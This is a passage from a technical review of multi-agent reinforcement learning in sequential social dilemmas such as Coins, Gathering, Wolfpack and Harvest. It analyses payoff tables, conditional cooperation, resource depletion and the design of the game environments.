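Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extend the idea to Markov games. They call a policy cooperative if it helps to maximise the sum of both players' returns, and a game a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium. Even in such a game, two players may earn as much as full cooperators if each threatens to defect if the other stops cooperating. Neither gains by cheating, so the threats are never carried out. According to the folk theorems of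 game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in this way. A table with only "always cooperate" and "always defect" omits these conditional policies, so mutual defection can appear to be the only stable outcome when the full game also has cooperative equilibria.

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other player notices it soon enough. Suppose each step of an endless game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and a player responds to cheating by defecting forever. A cheater earns 4 per step until the other player notices and 1 per step afterwards, while mutual cooperation earns 3 per step throughout. With a discount factor of 0.99, cheating earns a lower discounted total than cooperating if the other player notices within 109 steps, and a higher one if noticing takes longer.

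Lerer and Peysakhovich built a conditional cooperator and tested it in Coins, a game on a 5 × 5 board. A player earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They trained one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to maximise only the player's own. The conditional cooperator starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner departs from this policy, the agent uses simulation to estimate how much the partner gained by doing so and adds the gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating.

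The average scores imply R = 68, P = 2, S = −56 and T = 109 for the two trained policies, a clear Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earned a player 41 more than cooperating against a pure cooperator, but 33 less against the conditional cooperator. Two conditional cooperators scored 63 each, almost as much as two pure cooperators. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed partner learned to exploit the pure cooperator and to cooperate with the conditional one.

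A simpler version defected forever as soon as its partner did anything the cooperative policy would not have done. It scored 2 against a copy of itself, no better than two defectors, because two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coins and it treated these harmless differences as defection.

Conditional cooperation also needs memory. The current picture of the Coins board doesn't show who took whose coins earlier, so an agent that sees only it cannot reward past cooperation. Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and agents may learn it.

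### Partial observation

The conditional cooperator in Coins could see the whole board and its partner's actions, but an agent in an orchard often can't see who is cleaning the river or who took the last apple from a distant patch. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose that such an agent should judge its partner by the rewards the agent itself has received. They show that this works in a large class of games but also find limits, and they argue that agents need to understand the intentions behind an action as well as its consequences.

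In the corridor, A can have trouble telling whether B is still cleaning. Suppose A eats under the tree while B keeps the river clean out of A's sight. An empty tree then bears an apple with probability one half on each step. If A concludes that B has stopped cleaning after five steps in a row without an apple, it will raise a false alarm every 62 steps on average, or about 16 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. If A waits for ten such steps, false alarms come only about every 2,000 steps, but A takes longer to notice real defection. With a full view, A could see whether B was cleaning. If a clean river always produced an apple, a single step without one would prove that something was wrong.

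In a larger group, an agent can't tell from a fall in its rewards which of the others caused it. If it responds by stopping cleaning, it also hurts those who still clean. It can target a single agent with a beam, but only one within range. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work on Harvest in which agents sustained the apples by temporarily removing rivals with a beam, without learning restraint.

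Language models also struggled with limited information in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Each agent saw a window of 11 × 11 squares and only its own score, and could not communicate. Teams of five copies of the same model played five rounds on the same map and kept notes between rounds. In the cleaning game, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents in nearly every team. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Guo and colleagues suggest that agents who see only their own apples may attribute a good score to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

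In the harvesting game, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive longest, but they did worse from the third round on, when almost all the agents concluded that restraint wouldn't benefit them because the others would strip the patches anyway. All five agents were copies of the same model, so each was contributing to the behaviour it blamed on the others.

Selfish agents can fail to cooperate even when they see the whole map. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents on both kinds of game with this full view, and selfish agents rarely cleaned the river. They then retrained their agents with a window of 15 × 15 squares to see how it affected methods that had produced cooperation with the full view. These methods let an agent estimate how well others are doing from what those others see and do, without being told their rewards.

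With only a partial view of the map, agents that gave credit to actions that benefited others, without comparing themselves with those others, produced as many apples in the cleaning game as they had with the full view. Adding memory improved their results further. Agents that disliked inequality stopped cooperating. They estimated the others' current rewards as accurately as before, but they also tried to predict future rewards from the small part of the map they could see, so they reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. When Mohamed and colleagues removed the prediction, cooperation partly returned. The partial-view agents trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million, so the comparison with the full view is not exact, but removing the prediction tests its effect directly.

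### Skill

Agents in a grid world have to learn how to defect as well as how to cooperate, and Hughes and colleagues point out that this can protect cooperation. An agent that already cooperates will defect clumsily at first, and may stop trying if it loses more reward through its mistakes than it gains by defecting. The agents' capacity to learn also matters. In both of Leibo and colleagues' games, the size of the neural network affected how often agents defected.

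Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, show how far trained agents' payoffs can differ from those in the rules. They built a Stag Hunt on a 5 × 5 board fully visible to both agents. Two agents that reached the stag together earned 25 each. An agent lost 1 for reaching the stag alone and earned 2 for reaching a plant. Each episode ended once both agents had received a reward.

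The researchers made eight versions of the game by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random squares, whether the stag's starting square was fixed or random, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. They trained pairs of independent agents five times in each version, for 4 million steps per run. In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they almost always settled for plants. Further training, with a search for better learning settings, didn't help.

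The agents in these three versions could hunt together. Yasir and colleagues first trained them in a version where plants gave no reward and every step subtracted 0.5, then returned them to the original rules, where they still hunted together often enough to earn far more than foragers. They used these agents as cooperators and the agents that had settled for plants as defectors, and measured the payoffs over 5,000 episodes. The table gives the first player's payoffs. The last column, calculated from these payoffs, shows how likely the partner must be to cooperate for cooperating to earn more than defecting.

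| Version | R | P | S | T | Required chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in the rules | 25 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 12% |
| Wandering stag, all starts fixed | 15.29 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 10% |
| Wandering stag, agents start at random | 10.76 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 14% |
| Wandering stag, all starts random | 8.38 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 19% |

All three measured tables are still Stag Hunts, but R is far below 25. Each agent receives only one reward per episode, so the averages imply that two cooperators caught the stag together in about 60 per cent of episodes in the easiest of the three versions and about a third in the hardest. R therefore depended on how well the agents could hunt as well as on the designer's rules.

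The results only partly support Yasir and colleagues' conclusion that complexity pushes agents towards the safer but poorer equilibrium, which they call risk-dominant. Agents learned to hunt when the stag both started and moved at random, provided that their own starting squares were fixed, but failed when only its movement was random, so more randomness didn't always mean less cooperation. The payoffs don't explain the failure. By the usual definition, the risk-dominant choice is the better one against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage. Here that is hunting, which would earn 12 on average under the written payoffs, compared with 2 for foraging. Discounting can't explain the failure on such a small board either, because a reward of 25 would have to arrive about 250 steps later than a reward of 2 to be worth less.

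Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the main obstacle was learning to hunt. The researchers trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. This removed the risk that one agent would desert the other, but the policy still failed in the same three versions.

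## Tagging and joint hunting: the Gathering and Wolfpack games

In the Stag Hunt of Yasir and colleagues, cooperating took more skill than defecting, and many agents never learned how. Leibo and colleagues had earlier compared two games that differ in whether cooperating or defecting is harder to learn. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase the same prey, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In Gathering, two agents pick apples and can temporarily remove each other from the game, and attacking is harder to learn than picking apples in peace. Both games can produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

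### Gathering

An agent in Gathering earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, the respawn time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the map for a fixed number of steps, the tag-out time. A hit changes neither agent's score, so an agent's only reason to attack is to have the apples to itself. Apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick, so the agents can't ruin the supply by eating too fast, as they can in Harvest.

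A simplified version shows how the respawn and tag-out times create greed and fear. Suppose an agent can eat at most one apple every two steps, and two peaceful agents share whatever grows. A defector spends five steps lining up its two hits without eating, then has the map to itself until its rival returns. Two defectors duel for five steps without eating, and each wins half of the duels. The table gives the number of apples an agent eats in 600 steps.

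| Apples growing per step | Tag-out time | R | P | S | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 25 steps | 300 | 125 | 50 | 250 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.6 | 25 steps | 180 | 125 | 50 | 250 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.6 | 5 steps | 180 | 75 | 150 | 150 | no dilemma |
| 0.3 | 25 steps | 90 | 75 | 30 | 150 | fails 2R > T + S |

Greed requires both scarce apples and a long tag-out. When apples are plentiful, a rival doesn't reduce how many the agent can eat, and when the tag-out is short, the extra apples don't make up for the time spent aiming. Fear comes from the tag-out alone. A peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one spends most of the episode off the map, while an agent that fights back gets some time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues explain fear the same way, noting that two defectors in their game typically took turns tagging each other.

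In the last row, one agent can eat everything that grows, so an attack moves apples from one agent to the other without reducing the total. A designer who keeps making apples scarcer to intensify the conflict can therefore remove most of its harm to the group.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps at many combinations of the two times. They measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were on the map. Agents fired most when apples were scarce and tag-outs were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and where an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose. Although the paper calls the tag-out time the "cost of conflict", a longer one doesn't deter attacks, because the attacker benefits while the victim is off the map.

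### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, a capture occurs when either wolf touches the prey. If the other wolf is outside the capture radius, the capturing wolf earns a lone reward. If both are inside it, each earns a higher team reward. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that scavengers might steal the carcass from a single wolf but not from two. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

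Leibo and colleagues explain the motives for defecting in Gathering but not in Wolfpack. A second simplified model can show how those motives might arise in Wolfpack. Suppose two cooperators make 80 captures in the time that lone hunters make 100, because the cooperators wait for each other. Two lone hunters make 50 captures each and are never in range of each other. When a lone hunter is paired with a cooperator, the hunter makes all 100 captures, and the cooperator is in range for some of them because it tries to stay close. A lone capture gives a reward of 1.

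| Team reward per wolf | Cooperator in range of a lone hunter's captures | R | P | S | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% | 96 | 50 | 24 | 104 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.5 | 20% | 120 | 50 | 30 | 110 | Stag Hunt |
| 1.2 | 60% | 96 | 50 | 72 | 112 | Chicken |
| 3 | 20% | 240 | 50 | 60 | 140 | no dilemma |

Greed appears when the team bonus is too small to make up for the time cooperators spend waiting. Fear appears when the radius is small, because a cooperator is then usually too far away to share in a lone hunter's captures. Widening the radius removes the fear, and a large enough bonus removes both greed and fear.

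To measure defection, Leibo and colleagues subtracted the average number of wolves per capture from two. Every capture involves one or two wolves, so the result is the share of lone captures. For example, an average of 1.7 wolves means that 30 per cent of captures were lone. This share fell as the team bonus and the capture radius grew. The effect of the radius is ambiguous, however, because a larger radius counts wolves that happen to be farther away as partners, which lowers the share even if the wolves behave exactly as before.

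### From trained agents to a payoff table

These rates describe behaviour but not payoffs. To find out whether a given setting of the rules met the formal definition of a sequential social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues estimated its empirical payoff matrix as follows:

1. Train agents under contrasting settings. For Gathering, these were plentiful apples with short tag-outs and scarce apples with long ones. For Wolfpack, they were a large radius and bonus and a small radius and bonus.
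2. Class the policies. Agents from the mild Gathering settings rarely fired and became the cooperators, while agents from the harsh settings became the defectors. In Wolfpack, the cooperators came from the settings with a large radius and bonus.
3. Draw one cooperating and one defecting policy for each player.
4. Play an episode of each of the four pairings, using the setting that the table is meant to describe.
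5. Enter the players' returns in the matching cells, then repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
6. Check the four conditions, with T − R as the measure of greed and P − S as the measure of fear.

Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on its radius and bonus. Some settings in both games were not social dilemmas.

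### Patience, stored experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and varied the agents' discount factor, the number of past steps each agent stored for training, and the size of its neural network.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more defection | more defection |
| More stored experience | less defection | less defection |
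| Larger network | more defection | less defection |

A higher discount factor makes agents more patient, which probably favours defection in Gathering because the benefit of an attack comes only later. When apples were very plentiful, even the patient agents did not learn to attack, since an agent couldn't pick apples as fast as they grew. The result in Wolfpack is harder to explain. A wolf that waits for its partner also gives up an early reward for a larger, later one, so one might expect patience to help cooperation.

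The agents stored either 100,000 or one million past steps. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger store gave agents more experience of the other agent, which helped them dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack. But a larger store also keeps older experience, which Wang and colleagues warn can mislead an agent if the other agent has since changed its behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

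Network size had opposite effects in the two games because a larger network made the harder behaviour easier to learn, and that behaviour was defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. To attack in Gathering, an agent has to line up with a moving rival and hit it twice, but it can collect apples while almost ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while a cooperator has to take account of both its partner and the prey. In their summary of the work, Leibo and colleagues report that larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of apple scarcity.

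A designer could try to capture this by measuring a separate payoff table for each network size. The poorer aim of small networks would then appear as a lower T. But even those tables would describe only finished policies, not how likely training is to find them, so two games with identical tables can respond in opposite ways when the agents become more capable.

The contrast is less clean because the two games have different payoffs. Leibo and colleagues compared network sizes across a range of team bonuses, and some Wolfpack settings are Stag Hunts or not dilemmas. In those settings, cooperating with a cooperator is in an agent's own interest, so a more capable selfish agent would probably do it more. A stricter comparison would use only settings of Gathering and Wolfpack with closely matching values of R, P, S and T.

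### Policies borrowed from other settings

The procedure for estimating the payoffs tests agents in settings where they did not train. A cooperator trained in a mild version of Gathering has rarely been fired at and may never have learned to dodge. In a harsh setting, it will earn less against an attacker than an experienced peaceful agent would, and the attacker will earn more. The estimate of S is then too low and the estimate of T too high, which exaggerates both fear and greed. The opposite error can occur in a mild setting, where an attacker trained in a harsh one may waste time firing instead of eating. The estimate of T is then too low, and the table may show no greed even though a more selective attacker would gain.

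Leibo and colleagues took their approach from empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates the payoffs of complex games by simulation. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, stress that the resulting table is a model, with noisy payoffs and usually only some of the possible strategies. Researchers therefore extend it in rounds, using each analysis to choose new strategies to simulate. Leibo and colleagues instead tested two fixed sets of policies. In Gathering, another round might add an agent that picks apples peacefully but dodges the beam or returns fire. If that agent did nearly as well against attackers as another attacker would, much of the measured fear would disappear.

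Yasir and colleagues later removed the mismatch between training and testing by having both hunters and foragers finish their training in the version of the game that the table described.

Wang and colleagues changed the agents' rewards rather than the game. They argue that changing the environment requires understanding it thoroughly, and may be impossible without access to the game's code. In their version of Gathering, apples took 40 steps to grow back and a tagged agent was out for 20. Defectors trained on their own rewards, while cooperators also received half of the other agent's. Wang and colleagues then played blends of the two policies against each other. Against a given partner, an agent earned more by being less cooperative, but the pair earned more in total when both were more cooperative. This conflict between individual and joint reward appeared at intermediate degrees of cooperation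 as well as at the extremes.

However, changing the rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate. In the simplified Gathering with 0.6 apples per step and tag-outs of 25 steps, an agent that attacks a peaceful one gains 70 apples, and the victim loses 130. An agent that values the other's apples at half its own would still gain a net 5 from attacking, so it would attack. An agent that values them as much as its own would not. A designer who uses this method therefore still has to check what the supposed cooperators do.

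Leibo and colleagues played episodes until their averages settled, but a designer can choose the number in advance with a bound from *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each estimate is the average of n independent episodes, the probability that every estimate is within ε of the true value is at least the product of

1 − 2 exp(−2ε²n)

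over all the payoffs. A table for two players with two policies each has eight payoffs. About 1,150 episodes per cell therefore give 95 per cent confidence that all eight are within 0.05. If an agent can earn anything from 0 to 300 apples, an error of 0.05 is 15 apples, so a measured difference of less than 30 between T and R would remain in doubt.

Yasir and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes per cell, so by the same bound each payoff estimate is within about 0.6 points of its true value, on a scale from −1 to 25. In each of their three tables, the measured fear was more than twice that error and R exceeded T by at least 6 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to have produced the Stag Hunts.

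### What beam use misses

The cooperator and defector labels in Gathering depend on how often agents fire, which only roughly indicates how much harm they do. An agent that fires rarely but accurately can do more damage than one that fires constantly and misses. An agent that shoots back to protect itself also looks aggressive, and in Harvest a similar beam can protect the apples from agents that take too many. Random exploration adds shots too, so an agent with eight actions that still acts at random on one step in ten fires on at least 1.25 per cent of steps.

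Counting shots also treats every peaceful agent as equally cooperative. Leibo and colleagues point out that two peaceful agents may still head for the same apple, wasting one agent's trip. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) suggests how much such waste can matter in a larger Gathering game with ten agents. A simple program that sent each agent to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples per step for the group, while the best programs written by a language model averaged 4.59. When given feedback on measures such as equality as well as reward, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and avoided attacks. All ten agents ran the same program, so the experiment shows what better coordination can achieve but not what one agent would gain by attacking peaceful neighbours.

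One alternative is to judge actions by their consequences, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's conditional cooperator did in Coins. In Gathering, a designer could replay an episode from the same state with and without an agent's attacks and compare how many apples the rival collects. Missed shots that change nothing would not affect this comparison.

*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduces GameDistill, a method intended to find the two kinds of policy automatically. GameDistill lets two untrained agents play and saves the last three states before each reward. A neural network learns to predict both agents' rewards and some details of the game from these sequences. An algorithm then sorts the network's internal representations of the sequences into two groups, and each group serves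 as training data for a separate policy. In a small version of Coins, one group contained sequences in which an agent took a coin of its own colour, and the other contained sequences in which it took the other agent's coin.

This works in Coins because the harm happens at the same moment as the reward. It would probably fail in Gathering, where tagging earns no reward itself and the extra apples arrive over many later steps. A sequence of three states that ends with an apple would usually leave out the attack that made the apple available. The method also needs information chosen by the designer, such as the colour of the coin, so it still requires some human judgment.

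Some later versions of the two games change the rules so much that the original measures no longer apply. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version of Gathering in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent can harm the other by overharvesting without firing, so a low rate of fire is no longer evidence of cooperation. This version also prevents two agents from tagging each other out on the same step. This can raise the payoff for mutual defection, because nobody eats while both agents are off the map.

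In the version of Wolfpack used in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), at least two hunters must be next to the prey to capture it. Each of them then receives a reward equal to twice the number of hunters there, while a hunter that is next to the prey alone loses 0.5. For two hunters who each decide whether to approach, R is 4, P and T are 0, and S is −0.5. This is a Stag Hunt with fear but no greed, and approaching has a higher expected reward than staying away if the probability that the other hunter approaches is greater than 1/9.

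## Resource depletion: the Harvest game

In Harvest, unlike in Gathering, agents that eat too fast can permanently destroy the supply of apples. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained agents on an early version called the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). They adapted it from laboratory experiments in which people steered figures around a screen and earned money for the resources they collected. Hughes and colleagues' Harvest works the same way, as does Commons Harvest in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test environments for groups of agents.

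### How apples grow back

An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. The chance that an apple reappears on an empty tree square depends on how many apples hang within two squares of it. The three versions use different probabilities per step:

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | *Melting Pot 2.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
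| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Hughes and colleagues measure distance along the grid lines and *Melting Pot 2.0* measures it in a straight line, but at a radius of two both methods include the same twelve squares. The differences in regrowth probability matter much more. With one apple nearby, an apple takes an average of 100 steps to regrow on an empty square under the first rule, 200 under the second and 1,000 under the third.

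Suppose a patch has five trees in the shape of a plus sign, far from any others. Each tree is within two squares of the other four, so every empty square has the same number of apples nearby. The table shows the average number of new apples per step, which is the number of empty squares times the regrowth probability.

| Apples standing | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | *Melting Pot 2.0* |
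|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apples regrow only when a patch has both empty squares and standing apples, and they regrow fastest when three are standing. An agent that strips the patch gets five apples, while one that starts by eating two and then eats only the new ones gets about 102 in 1,000 steps under either of the first two rules and about 52 under the third.

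The arrangement of the trees also affects whether a stripped patch can recover. If a tree is within two squares of two patches, apples can spread from one patch back into the other after someone has stripped it. A patch in Commons Harvest with no apples within two squares of its edge never grows back once stripped. Hughes and colleagues designed their map so that some patches were only weakly linked in this way. A sustainable policy on that map must harvest mainly in the dense areas and spare the apples that connect patches.

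### What the last apple is worth

Suppose the five-tree patch is down to one apple. An agent can eat it for 1 point, or wait until the patch has three apples and then eat each new one that grows. The next table gives the value of waiting when the agent has the patch to itself. The values ignore walking time and use Perolat and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99.

| Regrowth rule | Average wait until three apples stand | Discounted value of leaving the last apple |
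|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 59 steps | 5.9 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 67 steps | 5.6 |
| *Melting Pot 2.0* | 317 steps | 0.84 |

Under the first two rules, leaving the last apple is worth more than five times as much as eating it. Under the third rule, leaving it is worth slightly less than eating it, so an agent with this discount factor should eat it even if no other agent can reach the patch. Without discounting, leaving it would yield about 34 apples over 1,000 steps. Willis and colleagues note that a patch in Commons Harvest recovers fully from a single apple given enough time, but an impatient agent has no reason to wait. The same agent should still avoid reducing a patch to one apple, because leaving the last three apples is worth about 5 points, while eating them is worth 3.

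The calculation changes when agents share the patch. Assume that they divide the future apples equally, that each is equally likely to get the last apple if several try to eat it, and that growth follows the first rule.

| Agents sharing the patch | Each agent's value if all leave the apple | Value to a single agent that eats it | Each agent's value if all try to eat it | Value to a single agent that abstains |
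|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

With two agents, the decision is a Stag Hunt. Neither agent gains by eating an apple that the other would spare, and sparing it is the better choice if the other agent will do the same with a probability above about 20 per cent. Once six or more agents share the patch, there is greed as well as fear. With twelve agents, for example, the one that eats the apple gains 1 point and loses its own 0.49-point share of future rewards, a net gain of 0.51, while the other eleven lose about 5.4 points between them.

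Whether Harvest is a social dilemma therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the regrowth rule. Under the slowest rule, a group with a discount factor of 0.99 would lose by sparing the last apple, so individual and group interests would no longer conflict at that point.

### Map size and the single-agent control

The number of agents also determines whether the group can exhaust the map. Suppose a map has 100 separate patches, and an agent needs 20 steps to strip one and walk to the next. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one agent can strip only half of the map, while twelve agents can strip all of it in about 170 steps. Perolat and colleagues designed their large map so that a single agent could not remove all the apples, but several harvesting together could do so fairly easily.

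An agent alone on such a map has little reason to spare a patch, since it can always find another. To test whether their agents could learn restraint, Perolat and colleagues put one agent on a much smaller map, where even an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The learning agent's return rose steadily during training, and the agent learned to harvest without destroying the stock, coming close to the best possible policy.

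This control helps explain why a group exhausts an orchard. The agents may have an incentive to take apples before others do, or they may not have learned that eating an apple now prevents other apples from growing later. The lone agent learned this with the same kind of deep Q-network that the researchers used for groups, which makes the second explanation less likely. That explanation remains possible because the group played on a larger map, where each agent saw a smaller share of the trees and other agents' harvesting obscured the effects of its own.

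A designer could keep the number of trees per agent the same in both games by training the lone agent on a map with one-twelfth of the trees, arranged in the same kinds of patches as on the group's map. If the lone agent still harvested sustainably and the group didn't, the difference would be easier to attribute to sharing.

### Twelve agents, from plenty to collapse and back

In the main experiment, twelve independent learners played on the large map, which had no internal walls. Each could fire a time-out beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit changed neither agent's score.

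Perolat and colleagues used four measures of group behavior. *Efficiency* is the group's total reward per step, and *equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. *Peace* is the average number of agents not in time-out. *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest gives a sustainability of about 500, and a group that strips the map early scores much lower.

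Training went through three phases:

1. **Naivety, up to about episode 900.** The agents began by moving at random and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total was close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents learned to head for dense areas and, since tagging brought no benefit, they stopped using the beam.
2. **Tragedy, from about episode 900.** The agents had become such good harvesters that the trees had no time to recover. At the worst point, they had eaten everything about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
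3. **Maturity, from about episode 1,500.** Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, tagging a rival left more for them. They gradually began to tag when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their original levels.

Each agent was learning to increase its own reward throughout, yet all of them received less reward in the second phase. The fall in sustainability shows that they were harvesting faster and running out of apples sooner. A designer who watched only the reward curve might mistake this for a failure of the learning algorithm.

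Tagging restored the stock because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time. If agents spend an average of 50 steps on the map before a tag removes them for 25, a group of twelve has only eight active members on average. Agents also spend some time aiming instead of eating, which further reduces harvesting.

Perolat and colleagues checked this explanation by repeating the experiment without the beam. The agents then frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended up considerably lower. The beam therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer harvesters from the effect of agents keeping rivals out of particular areas. Having the game remove agents at random, at the rate seen in the third phase, could separate the two.

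*Gossip Agents* attributes the recovery in the third phase to agents excluding competitors. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) instead describes learned restraint, with agents adopting strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the resource. The original evidence fits exclusion better, since peace fell as the apples recovered. The distinction matters to a designer because restrained agents should keep their orchard without the beam, whereas agents that depend on time-outs should lose it.

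The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-networks, though in a single run. When they trained agents with PPO, the group collapsed and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings. They suggest this is because PPO learns only from recent play, so once all the agents are greedy it has no other behaviour to learn from, while a deep Q-network can still learn from stored records of earlier episodes. They didn't test this explanation by giving PPO a store of old experience.

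Caftory and colleagues got PPO agents out of the collapse by changing their rewards. They trained a shared model to predict which of two episodes had the better outcome for the group, then used it to reward each agent. In one of two versions, the model learned, without being given the regrowth rule, to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. In the other version, it didn't learn this distinction, but the agents still recovered.

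### Walls, doors and territory

A private owner of the five-tree patch would value its last apple at 5.9, while an agent sharing the patch with eleven others would value its share of that apple at 0.49. An agent that can keep others out therefore has a selfish reason to harvest carefully. Guarding the patch need not reduce its harvest much, because with three apples standing, a new one appears only about every ten steps, so the owner can spend most of its time at the entrance.

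To see whether agents would discover this, Perolat and colleagues gave only one of the twelve agents a working beam. That agent learned to control a small part of the map, generally kept the apples there growing, and earned more than the others. The eleven agents without a beam moved over a larger area and exhausted it. All twelve received the same reward for eating an apple, but only the agent with the beam could leave apples uneaten and expect to eat them itself later.

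Next, the researchers gave all twelve agents the beam and changed the walls. Three of the maps had identical trees. On the first, walls enclosed four regions with one entrance each. The second had two more entrances per region, and the third had no interior walls. Income was more unequal where regions were easier to defend. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the rewards for a long time before the others caught up. The first to learn had no such advantage on the other two maps.

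A fourth map had one entrance per region but placed the trees in one corner closer together, so apples there grew back faster. With this small change, the early leader's advantage lasted instead of fading, and the others never reached comparable returns.

Private territory removes the conflict over how fast to harvest a patch, but agents then compete to own the patch. With four regions and twelve agents, at least eight agents can't have a region of their own, so the total harvest could rise while most agents get very little. Equality is therefore worth measuring alongside the total.

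In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues include three Commons Harvest maps that vary these conditions:

| Map | Layout | What protecting the apples requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open | no internal walls | restraint by everyone |
| Closed | two rooms, one entrance each | one guard per room |
| Partnership | two rooms, two entrances each | two guards per room |

The table describes what each layout makes possible, but agents still have to learn to use it. In Partnership, guarding one door does little good if the other guard leaves its door open, so the conflict over eating apples becomes partly a problem of trust, much like the Stag Hunt. The guards can share a healthy room if both stay at their doors, but if one leaves to eat, the other does better to eat too.

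Walls can protect apples even when no agent guards them. Guo and colleagues found that adding one selfish agent to a group of restrained ones badly reduced the others' returns on the Open map, because the selfish agent tended to eat the last apple in each patch. On the Closed map, it took more than one selfish agent to do comparable damage. After stripping one room, a lone selfish agent had to find the entrance to the other room and walk there, so the remaining apples survived longer.

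Agents trained with PPO on their own rewards did not learn to conserve apples on any of the three maps. They left an average of 0.9 apples on the Open map, 1.7 on the Closed map and 1.4 on the Partnership map. This fits Caftory and colleagues' finding that PPO agents remain stuck in resource collapse, and it suggests that a defensible room is not enough if agents never learn to defend it. The walls did make cooperation easier to induce, since agents on the Open map needed a fully common reward to do well, while those on the other two maps could keep a larger share of their own rewards.

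### Fines instead of time-outs

Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out beam with one that fines its target 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fires it. The time-out beam removes a rival for 25 steps, so the agent that fires it immediately faces less competition for nearby apples. A fined rival stays in the game and can keep eating, so the agent that fined it benefits only if the rival learns to behave differently, and the whole group shares that benefit.

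Punishment by fine is therefore a public good, and selfish agents have little reason to provide it. Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents failed to sustain the orchard. In a group of five, one agent that disliked getting less reward than the others was enough to sustain it, because that agent fined those that overharvested.

The apples lasted longer, but the group lost a lot of its reward to fines. Each successful fine destroys 51 points in total, which the five-tree patch would take 510 steps to earn back at its best harvest rate of one apple every ten steps. Such a group therefore scores much better when measured by apples eaten than by points.

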